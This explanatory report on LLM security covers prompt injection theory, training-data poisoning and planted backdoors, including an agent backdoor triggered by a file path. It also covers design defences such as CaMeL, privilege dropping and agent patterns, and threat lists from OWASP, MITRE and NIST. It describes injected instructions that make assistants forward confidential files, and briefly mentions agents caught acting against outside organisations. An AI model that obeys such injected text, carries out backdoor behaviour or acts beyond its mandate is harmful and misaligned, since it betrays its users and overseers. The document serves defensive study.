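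People saw more defences fail between 2023 and 2025, but nobody proved that a fix was impossible. BSI later issued a guide to countermeasures and warned that even top AI providers were struggling to defend their models against instructions hidden in websites, emails and code, as The Decoder reported in *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

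The agencies differ in how they frame the problem. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), which Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, published six days before David C's post, places LLMs in the "never-ending story" of data that computers mistake for code. One of its comparisons is an actor who smuggles a wedding vow into a colleague's script, raising the question of whether the colleague is now married. David C accepts that prompt injection looks like part of this story at first. He thinks the resemblance is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect something like a parameterised query.

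### Does it follow from next-token prediction?

The argument's weak point is the step from "LLMs have no built-in distinction" to "nobody may ever be able to give them one". Computer memory shows why. It holds only numbers, and nothing about a number reveals whether it belongs to a program or to somebody's address. Attackers exploited this through buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold, and the excess ends up where the processor may run it as code.

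Engineers responded by adding the missing distinction. David C himself mentions a feature of ARM processors that tags memory and enforces the separation. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of the No-Execute bit, which AMD introduced in 2003 and which lets a system mark areas of memory from which the processor must not run code. According to the paper, containing the problem took roughly three decades and many layers of defence, so the history is only moderately encouraging. Still, buffer overflows were not incurable, even though memory contains only numbers.

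Predicting the next token also does not restrict what a developer can feed into a model. The software could label every token with its source, and the model would still only predict the next one. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built models that work roughly like this.

An LLM first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the employer or the candidate wrote it, and the model has to infer its role from the surrounding text. In ASIDE, the software alters the embedding of every token that arrives as data by taking the numbers in pairs and giving each pair a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The "approve" in the CV then has a different embedding from the "approve" in the employer's instructions. The candidate can't undo this by typing, because the software applies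 the rotation according to where the text came from.

Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six existing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained these models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of tasks and answers, with no attacks included. For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, with special tags around the instructions and the data and a prompt explaining which was which.

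One test used 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The researchers slipped an unrelated instruction into either part, and a model scored well if it carried out the ones among its instructions but not the ones in its data. The rotation raised scores by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The models remained about as useful as before. Indirect prompt injections also succeeded less often. These are the attack success rates, averaged across the models, on two standard sets of tests:

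| Test | Tags only | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The results count against any claim that a next-token predictor must treat instructions and data alike. The protection is still far weaker than that of a parameterised query, since more than a third of the attacks in the last row worked. The rotation gives the model information about the source of each token, but the model has to learn from examples how to use it, and does so imperfectly. An earlier design, ISE, added a learned adjustment to data embeddings instead of a rotation. It barely changed the attack success rates in these tests, so supplying a label is not enough by itself.

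ASIDE also works only if each token's role is known in advance. That's easy in an email program that always treats messages as data, but much harder in a general assistant whose user says, "Read the message from my accountant and do what she asks." The user has given part of the data the authority of an instruction, and a system that never acts on emails would be safe but unable to do what the user asked. Zverev and colleagues leave such cases for future work. They also tested attacks only in single exchanges, whereas an agent may process text from dozens of sources before it finishes a task.

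Pant and colleagues, who work as independent researchers, attempt the proof that David C does not. They imagine someone trying to tell, from the numbers inside a model, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who could try repeatedly might need no more than that.

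For single tokens in an ordinary model, the overlap is obvious, because "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. But an LLM bases its decisions on later calculations that take in the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that the patterns overlap there too. They argue that this assumption is mild, and it probably is for current models, given how often injections succeed in practice. Still, whether those patterns must overlap is the point in dispute. Their proof about single tokens would not apply to ASIDE, which gives the same word different embeddings in the two roles.

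Their definition of security also doesn't quite capture resistance to prompt injection. It requires a model to make the same decisions about refusing requests or using tools when an outsider's text changes form but not meaning, for example from plain English to Base64. A model that obeyed every injected command, in any form, would meet this definition. So a proof that no model of the kind they study can guarantee this property does not quite show that none can resist prompt injection.

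Pant and colleagues also list designs that their theorem does not cover. A model could process trusted and untrusted text separately and combine them only at a controlled point. It could have fixed limits on which parts of its input may influence which calculations. Or a mechanism outside the model could decide whether a tool may run. Their impossibility result therefore applies to LLMs that lack enforced separation, much as BSI's warning applied to current technology. David C likewise writes that "current" LLMs enforce no boundary inside a prompt, but the "never" in his conclusion goes further than that premise.

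A company choosing a chatbot in 2026 should plan as if David C were right, because no work on separating instructions from data inside the model has yet produced anything a bank could rely on. The distinction matters much more to researchers. If next-token prediction itself caused the weakness, work on new designs would be a waste of time, but early results suggest that it isn't.

### Data poisoning as a counter-case

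Martin R examined two weaknesses in 2023, prompt injection and data poisoning, so even a complete account of prompt injection would cover only one of them. Researchers understand data poisoning in outline, since a model trained on bad text will learn some of what is in it. They have been much less successful at predicting how much bad text an attacker needs, or how it will affect the model once training is finished.

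Martin R cited *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), in which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could get material into a training set at all. They found two ways to do it.

Some datasets are too large to pass around, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and let each user download the contents. Addresses expire, and anyone can buy an expired one and put new material there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets they examined.

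Their other method used Wikipedia, which matters more for chatbots because LLMs train on its text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers download snapshots of the site, and the software that makes them goes through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before the software reaches it can get the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site moments later.

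Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. They told the datasets' maintainers about the problem, and six of the ten datasets adopted checks that reveal whether the material has changed. Carlini and colleagues did not study how planted text affects a language model. Researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models had a natural protection, because an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text as the developer added more clean text.

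Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones, as is normal practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

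Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its prompt but write normally otherwise.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An earlier experiment had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for the same model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

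The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

So large models may have little of the natural protection that the older estimates relied on. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from Carlini's work that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in a copy of Wikipedia, which is far more text than a few hundred documents contain.

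The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and Anthropic said in its announcement that the finding concerned simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. A bank would worry far more about a chatbot that leaks account numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the experiments do not show that 250 documents could teach one of the most advanced models to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant.

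### What the later experiments settled

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned text was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

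The backdoor survived, and with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7 per cent of test requests that contained the trigger. The researchers counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt could be much lower. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type without any help from an attacker. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input, the rate was only 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on clean requests, so a developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

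Poisoned documents that simply stated the rule, such as a technical note that a certain path triggers a certain command, worked far better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed it. For the file path, the imitation conversations reached just 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest, but haven't established, that the plain statements teach the model something like a fact, which later training doesn't correct.

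Separating instructions from data would do little against such a backdoor, because the file path contains no instruction and the harmful association is already in the model when the user starts typing.

These results do not confirm that a few hundred documents would be enough for a serious attack. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in the earlier study, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, again allowing 32 attempts. They had the budget for only one training run at that level. The behaviour was harder to plant than gibberish and had to survive more training, and the comparison cannot show which of the two weakened the attack.

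Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more at risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file path rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in the larger ones. But all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the trend does not show what happens when a bigger model also gets more clean data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. In that study, researchers planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one of two named things. After instruction training, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. A mild preference and a memorised command may behave differently, but nobody has a theory that would have predicted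 the difference.

The claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters has also needed qualifying. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the peak success rate stayed between 42 and 62 per cent however many clean examples they added, up to 400,000, which fits the claim. With 500, extra clean data eventually weakened the effect. Without any clean data, one model hardly learned the behaviour even from 100,000 poisoned examples. Adding clean data therefore made the poisoning more effective in that model, which a rule based only on the number of poisoned examples would not predict.

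Even the general harm that poisoned text does to a model, apart from any backdoor, is hard to explain. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of the training data, ε, increased. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the harm should grow in proportion to ε², so doubling the poison would quadruple it. In their training runs, it instead grew as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and the stage of training. They can derive such a law if rare but informative examples play a large enough role in learning, but they present the link to real LLMs as a hypothesis.

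Applying these results to the largest commercial models is extrapolation. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but say they lacked the training budget to confirm it. Many developers also now add a stage between the initial training and the later polishing, with a higher share of carefully chosen text. It is unknown how well poisoning works when this stage is included.

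## The view that established security practice covers most of the risk

The third view in the agencies' documents starts from limiting what a model can do. A bank can decide which accounts a rented model can access, even if the bank cannot tell whether somebody has planted a backdoor in the model. Martin R argued in 2023 that no model exists in isolation, so developers can design the rest of the system to keep a model failure from becoming a catastrophe. His simplest example was a set of fixed rules on top of the model that blocks damaging actions even when the model is prompted to take them.

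The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" in their May 2026 guidance on agents. AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The agencies therefore tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks. These include practices such as least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires, and defence in depth, which means overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is fatal. In the same document, the agencies call reliable validation of agents nearly impossible. This is compatible with their advice, because a company can remove an agent's access to the payroll without knowing how the agent would have behaved there.

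The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has turned this view into a checklist. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), specification TS 104 223, contains 13 principles and expands them into 72 that an organisation can track. The principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The revised version, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), is a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

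Both versions of the ETSI document define AI security as a subset of cyber security, and most of the 13 titles, such as those on securing infrastructure, securing the supply chain and maintaining regular updates, would apply equally well to traditional software. But the introduction justifies a separate document by listing ways in which AI differs from traditional software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so ETSI does not claim that the old rules are enough.

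### The cases from 2023

Martin R supported the view with cases, and in most of them the model was blameless.

MathGPT, the service that turned questions into code and ran it, comes closest to a failure of the model. A better model might have refused to write code unrelated to mathematics. But the researcher obtained a secret key because running the code gave access to the system that held it. If the developers had run the code in a sandbox with no secrets inside, the same prompt would have done little harm.

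Attackers can exploit model files without using a prompt. Developers often download a trained model instead of training their own, and many save and load models with Pickle, a Python library. A Pickle file can contain commands that the computer runs while loading it, so an attacker can take over the machine before the model produces any output. The fault lies in the file format. Martin R suggested using a safer format or a scanning tool, though scanners may miss the most sophisticated attacks. His main advice was to use trusted sources and check the file's digital signature. These measures would not catch a backdoor that came from the publisher's own training data, because the poisoned model would still have a valid signature.

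In March 2023, security researchers found a critical flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. It let a remote attacker read any file on the computer running the MLflow server. The flaw was in ordinary server software, and installing the update fixed it.

The malicious PyTorch package used a trick called dependency confusion. PyTorch kept the genuine component in its own repository, but installation software normally installed a package of the same name from PyPI, the public repository, instead. Many users therefore got the attacker's version, which collected sensitive information from their machines. Another package, chatgpt-api, stole users' credentials and had little to do with LLMs apart from its name.

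Ordinary software was therefore solely at fault in every case except MathGPT, where it was partly at fault. That supports the view, but Martin R picked the cases to make this point, and he introduced all but MathGPT as problems in machine-learning systems and tools other than LLMs. The cases show that a company running a chatbot has plenty of ordinary flaws to fix, but not what share of its risk those flaws make up. The bank example, which David C published the same day, involves neither a malicious package nor an unpatched server.

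### Assuming the model will be fooled

People who hold a stronger version of this view do not try to make the model trustworthy. They accept that an attacker who gets text into the prompt may be able to steer the LLM, since it cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and they use ordinary software to limit what the LLM can do if that happens. They agree with the second view about the weakness and differ mainly on how much protection is possible despite it.

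Similarly, David C recommends that an LLM's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. He credits this rule to an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Suppose an accountant has an assistant that can read, send and delete her email, and she asks it to summarise a message from a stranger. While the prompt contains only her request, the assistant has her privileges. Once the software adds the stranger's message, the assistant should be able to do only what the stranger could do, and a stranger cannot send mail from her account, delete anything or open her payslip. The software therefore switches those tools off before the model processes the message. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the payslip, the model may well attempt to follow it, but the tools it would need are unavailable. It can still summarise the message.

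The rule has to cover the contents of the prompt as well as the tools. If the payslip were already in the prompt, the stranger's text could get the model to copy part of it into a web link, and the accountant might click the link. Read strictly, the rule keeps each message apart from anything its sender isn't allowed to see, including other people's messages, so the software would have to run the model separately for each sender to summarise a whole inbox.

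A security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977 already contained the main idea. In one version, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything above it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues apply this model to agents in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They point out that this works only if the software knows where each piece of text came from. If somebody tricks an accountant into pasting a stranger's text into her own request, the software will treat it as hers.

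### How CaMeL works

David C describes CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain this kind of design with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. In CaMeL, the request would go through these steps:

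1. A privileged LLM, which plans the work but never sees outside text, receives the request and writes a short program:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message = LLM("format this data", schedule)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It reads the calendar and stores the result where the privileged LLM cannot see it.

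3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the calendar text to a quarantined LLM, which has no tools and can only return text.

4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.

5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that somebody set in advance. If only the user may read an entry about a medical appointment, the interpreter can stop the email or ask the user to approve it.

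Suppose an outsider sends the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward her contacts. The instruction may change the quarantined LLM's output, but the program has no line that reads the contacts, and that output can't add one. The outsider can still change what the boss reads, for example by inventing a meeting.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds it was built to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run, but a bank might gladly pay more to rule out a whole class of theft.

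CaMeL's designers did not try to stop attacks that only produce misleading text. It would therefore have offered no guarantee against the phishing message that Blue41's testers got a bank's assistant to show in the bank's own app. The designers also showed that private data can leak through a program's behavior. For instance, if an attacker can make the program fail only when a private value meets some condition, the failure reveals something about that value.

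The ideas behind CaMeL come from computer security research of the 1960s and 1970s, but a company can't install it like a software update, because developers have to rebuild the agent around the interpreter. The view that established practice covers most of the risk is therefore well supported if it refers to security principles, but much less so if it means that a company's security team already knows how to apply them to chatbots.

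### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's designers, set out six patterns for building agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't handle requests the developers did not foresee |
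| Plan-then-execute | The LLM fixes its list of tool calls before it sees outside text | It can't change course, and outside text can still alter what goes into an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate LLM without tools handles each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The task has to split into independent parts |
| Dual LLM | One LLM has tools but handles outside text only as sealed values, while another processes the text without tools | An attacker can still tamper with the contents of a sealed value |
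| Code-then-execute | The LLM writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Outside text can still alter the contents of a message |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the LLM writes its reply | The LLM can't refer back to the request |

The last pattern deals with malicious users. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to give a huge discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request along with the added instruction, and the LLM writes its reply from the search results alone.

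The patterns protect some applications better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list map-reduce as suitable for screening CVs. A separate LLM processes each CV, so a hidden line in one cannot affect another candidate's result. The line can still improve the result of the candidate who wrote it, which is all the candidate in David C's example wanted.

They also do not claim to have made general-purpose assistants safe. They think such assistants are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as agents and their defences both rely on current LLMs.

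Germany's BSI, which had called the weakness intrinsic in 2023, later took a similar approach to design. In August 2025, Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported that BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, had written a paper on zero trust, which means that no user or component gets access just because it is already inside the organisation's systems. According to ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the two agencies recommend limiting an LLM system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and having people supervise the critical ones. A company can limit access at any time, but making decisions transparent is harder because models are difficult to interpret.

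### Assistants that need private data and outside text

An agent with a narrow job loses little under these restrictions. But people want assistants that can combine their private information with whatever arrives from outside, and an attacker needs the same combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to reply to an email with the information its sender wants, based on the user's recent messages. If the sender is a stranger, the privilege rule forbids this, because a stranger has no right to search the user's mail.

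Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so planning everything in advance would make it only slightly less useful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks built on nearly the opposite assumption. In each one, the agent has to adapt its plan as it works and follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds along the way, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

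They tested ten defences, nearly all on several models. The figures below for CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT and an undefended agent come from the tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Progent checks each tool call against rules that change as the agent works, while DRIFT makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, a version of Llama trained to resist injected instructions.

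| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with GPT-4o or any of the other three models that Li and colleagues report. Its perfect security score therefore means little, because an agent that gets nothing done can't carry out an attacker's instructions either.

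Meta SecAlign, a defence inside the model, offered the best balance, which counts against the view that it is better to limit a model than to improve it. But Li and colleagues used a fixed, well-known style of attack and acknowledge that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models. A 9 per cent success rate for such attacks would still be alarming in a system that makes payments.

CaMeL's score of zero is also weaker evidence against it than it looks. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning, but by their count just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL would normally ask when outside text has influenced an action. Neither set of tasks is a sample of what people ask real assistants to do, so CaMeL's effect in ordinary use could range from a minor nuisance to making the assistant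 useless.

Planning in advance can be extended further than these results suggest. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner tries to predict what might appear and writes a branch for each possibility, such as closing a cookie banner if there is one. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. In tests with ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

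It also made a new attack possible, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie banner, and the agent clicks on it because its own plan includes a step for closing cookie banners. Rules about tool calls, such as one that forbids sending email to strangers, are little help here because a click at the same point can do different things depending on what is on the screen.

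Progent is easier to adopt, because developers can add it to an existing agent without rewriting it. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small model on part of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. However, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from about 45 to 27 per cent, and each task took around 15 times as many LLM calls. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind, and the results have not been peer-reviewed.

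The obvious reply to the objection is to have the assistant prepare risky actions for the user to approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone at a desk who reads carefully. It works less well on a smartwatch, and tired people approve things they shouldn't. Even a careful reader can miss private data that an attacker has made the assistant encode in invisible characters.

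Otherwise, an organisation can choose not to automate such tasks, in line with the six agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk work. Avoiding the risk is a legitimate way to manage it, but this does little to help a bank whose customers already use the assistant.

### Rules written for people

The six agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and one of their scenarios suggests why. A customer-support agent receives broad access at startup, and the system keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling tool can then use account functions that should have required a new check each time, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

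A company might get away with a similar arrangement for a human clerk, who works slowly enough for a supervisor to notice something odd, but an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

Most of the remedies the agencies recommend are stricter versions of existing practice, such as checking authorisation at every request, giving each agent its own identity and using credentials that expire when the job is done. Engineers already do all of this with ordinary software, so the objection is mainly a reason for companies to apply familiar controls more often.

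Some of the other recommendations are less clearly established. The agencies suggest reputation scores for agents, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. If the second agent relies on an LLM, injected text may fool it too, as Narisetty and colleagues point out about models that screen for attacks. The agencies list these measures alongside expiring credentials without indicating which ones a company can rely on.

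### What developers know

Even a sound practice protects only the systems whose developers follow it. David C says that experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well. He bases this partly on conversations with other security professionals, many of whom assumed it was much like SQL injection. He also notes that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover prompt injection. He cites no survey, so his post doesn't show how common the misunderstanding is among developers.

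If he is right, the mistake is a particular problem for this view because it comes from established practice. A developer who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may spend weeks cleaning up the input and never reconsider the agent's permissions.

Simple restrictions, such as withholding a payment tool, don't require anyone to understand next-token prediction. For a more capable agent, though, somebody has to work out in advance which actions each task should allow, and *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that defences of this kind depend on a clean specification of what the agent is meant to do. Progent's designers had an LLM write the rules. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that in long tasks it blocked almost all the useful tools.

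Martin R had doubts about how well people followed even the basic advice. In 2023, after listing the standard precautions, he asked whether everyone was already doing this and answered, "Well..." The people who installed the fake PyTorch component were presumably developers, and checking where a package comes from was not a new idea.

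## Whether the published lists of threats are complete

Developers can limit what an agent may do only after somebody has thought of the ways an attacker might use it, and most developers start from a published list. In 2023 David C expected the known attacks to multiply. Since then, the software security foundation OWASP, the research organisation MITRE and the US standards agency NIST have done much of the cataloguing.

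Nobody can prove that a published list of threats is complete, because a missing entry is something its compilers did not think of. If they keep having to add new kinds of attack, they have probably not found them all, but an attack discovered later that fits an existing entry is some indirect evidence that the list is complete.

### What each list is for

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks for developers who need to know what to fix first. Practitioners vote on the order, and for the 2026 edition OWASP also checked the vote against incident records. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of experts contributed and people downloaded the new edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours.

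MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' methods, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on company networks. Both divide an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes one of the cases behind the catalogue. In 2020, Microsoft's testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used those to make the original approve requests it should have refused. ATLAS records cases like this as sequences of steps, so a security team can check whether it would have noticed each one.

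CyberDefenders describes the cases as real attacks on real systems, although this one was an exercise. MITRE is more careful and now grades the evidence for techniques in its ATLAS catalogue (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

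NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a chatbot unavailable, make it work incorrectly, extract private information from it or get round its owner's restrictions. The attacker may be able to change the training data or the model, send queries, or change a resource, such as a web page, that the model will process later.

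A researcher can look for gaps by pairing each of these goals with each kind of access and asking whether an attack exists for that pair. For example, NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection as a way for someone who controls only a web page to make a chatbot unavailable to other people. OWASP's ranking offers no comparable way to look for gaps.

The three organisations' lists also differ in scope. NIST leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy, whereas OWASP has an entry for misinformation. ATLAS includes ordinary break-ins used to reach the model, because MITRE took most of ATLAS's tactics from ATT&CK. Nobody was directing the agents that AISI caught acting against outside organisations in July 2026, so only OWASP's list has an obvious category for their behaviour, excessive agency.

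### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP published its third edition in early August 2026. This table shows the ten entries with their earlier ranks, and their earlier names where OWASP has changed them substantially.

| 2026 rank and entry | 2025 rank | 2023 rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | 8 |
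| 4. Supply chain | 3 | 5 |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 (training data poisoning) |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 (model denial of service) |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | 9 (overreliance) |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7 (system prompt leakage) | none |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | none |
| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | 2 (insecure output handling) |

The 2023 edition also listed insecure plugin design seventh and model theft tenth, but neither has a separate entry in the 2025 edition. Model theft is now part of unbounded consumption, which covers any excessive use of a model. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that OWASP widened the old entry on denial of service to include "denial of wallet", in which attackers run up a company's computing bill.

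One of the two threats added in 2025, vector and embedding weaknesses, concerns the way many chatbots look up documents. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An attacker may be able to plant a passage that comes up when it shouldn't. SC Media notes that if several companies share the system, one customer may be able to infer what is in another's documents, even though each has to log in.

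The other new entry was system prompt leakage, in which a user gets a chatbot to reveal its developer's instructions. In 2026 OWASP renamed it hidden context exposure and extended it to anything else in the prompt that users are not supposed to see, such as tool descriptions. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that supports this advice, in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 per cent of the prompts in some tests.

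Excessive agency, which covers systems with more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list in 2026. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. OWASP widened that entry, and its lower rank doesn't mean that the danger has shrunk.

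No entry in the 2026 edition is wholly new, but this does not show that the list is nearly complete, because OWASP always limits it to ten entries. To cover a new attack, OWASP has to fit it into an existing entry or drop another entry to make room. It has mostly broadened existing entries, so prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and sound, as well as instructions that stay in a system's memory after the conversation ends.

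OWASP also has a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. It covers models that act on their own, while the older list covers models that serve as one component of an application. The agentic list includes dangers that hardly arise with a single chatbot, such as insecure communication between agents and failures that spread between them. Invicti reports that OWASP's contributors consider neither list sufficient alone. The number of entries therefore grew from ten to twenty in about a year, although some overlap.

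### One email in three schemes

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search their email and files and send messages. A stranger sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction to find a confidential file and forward it. Later the employee asks the assistant about something else, the software adds the stranger's email to the prompt, and the assistant sends the file. The lists divide up this attack as follows:

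| Part of the attack | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stranger's text reaches the model | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, using control of a resource |
| The assistant uses its tools for the stranger | Excessive agency | AI agent tool invocation | Compromising connected resources |
| The file leaves the company | Sensitive information disclosure | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Privacy compromise |

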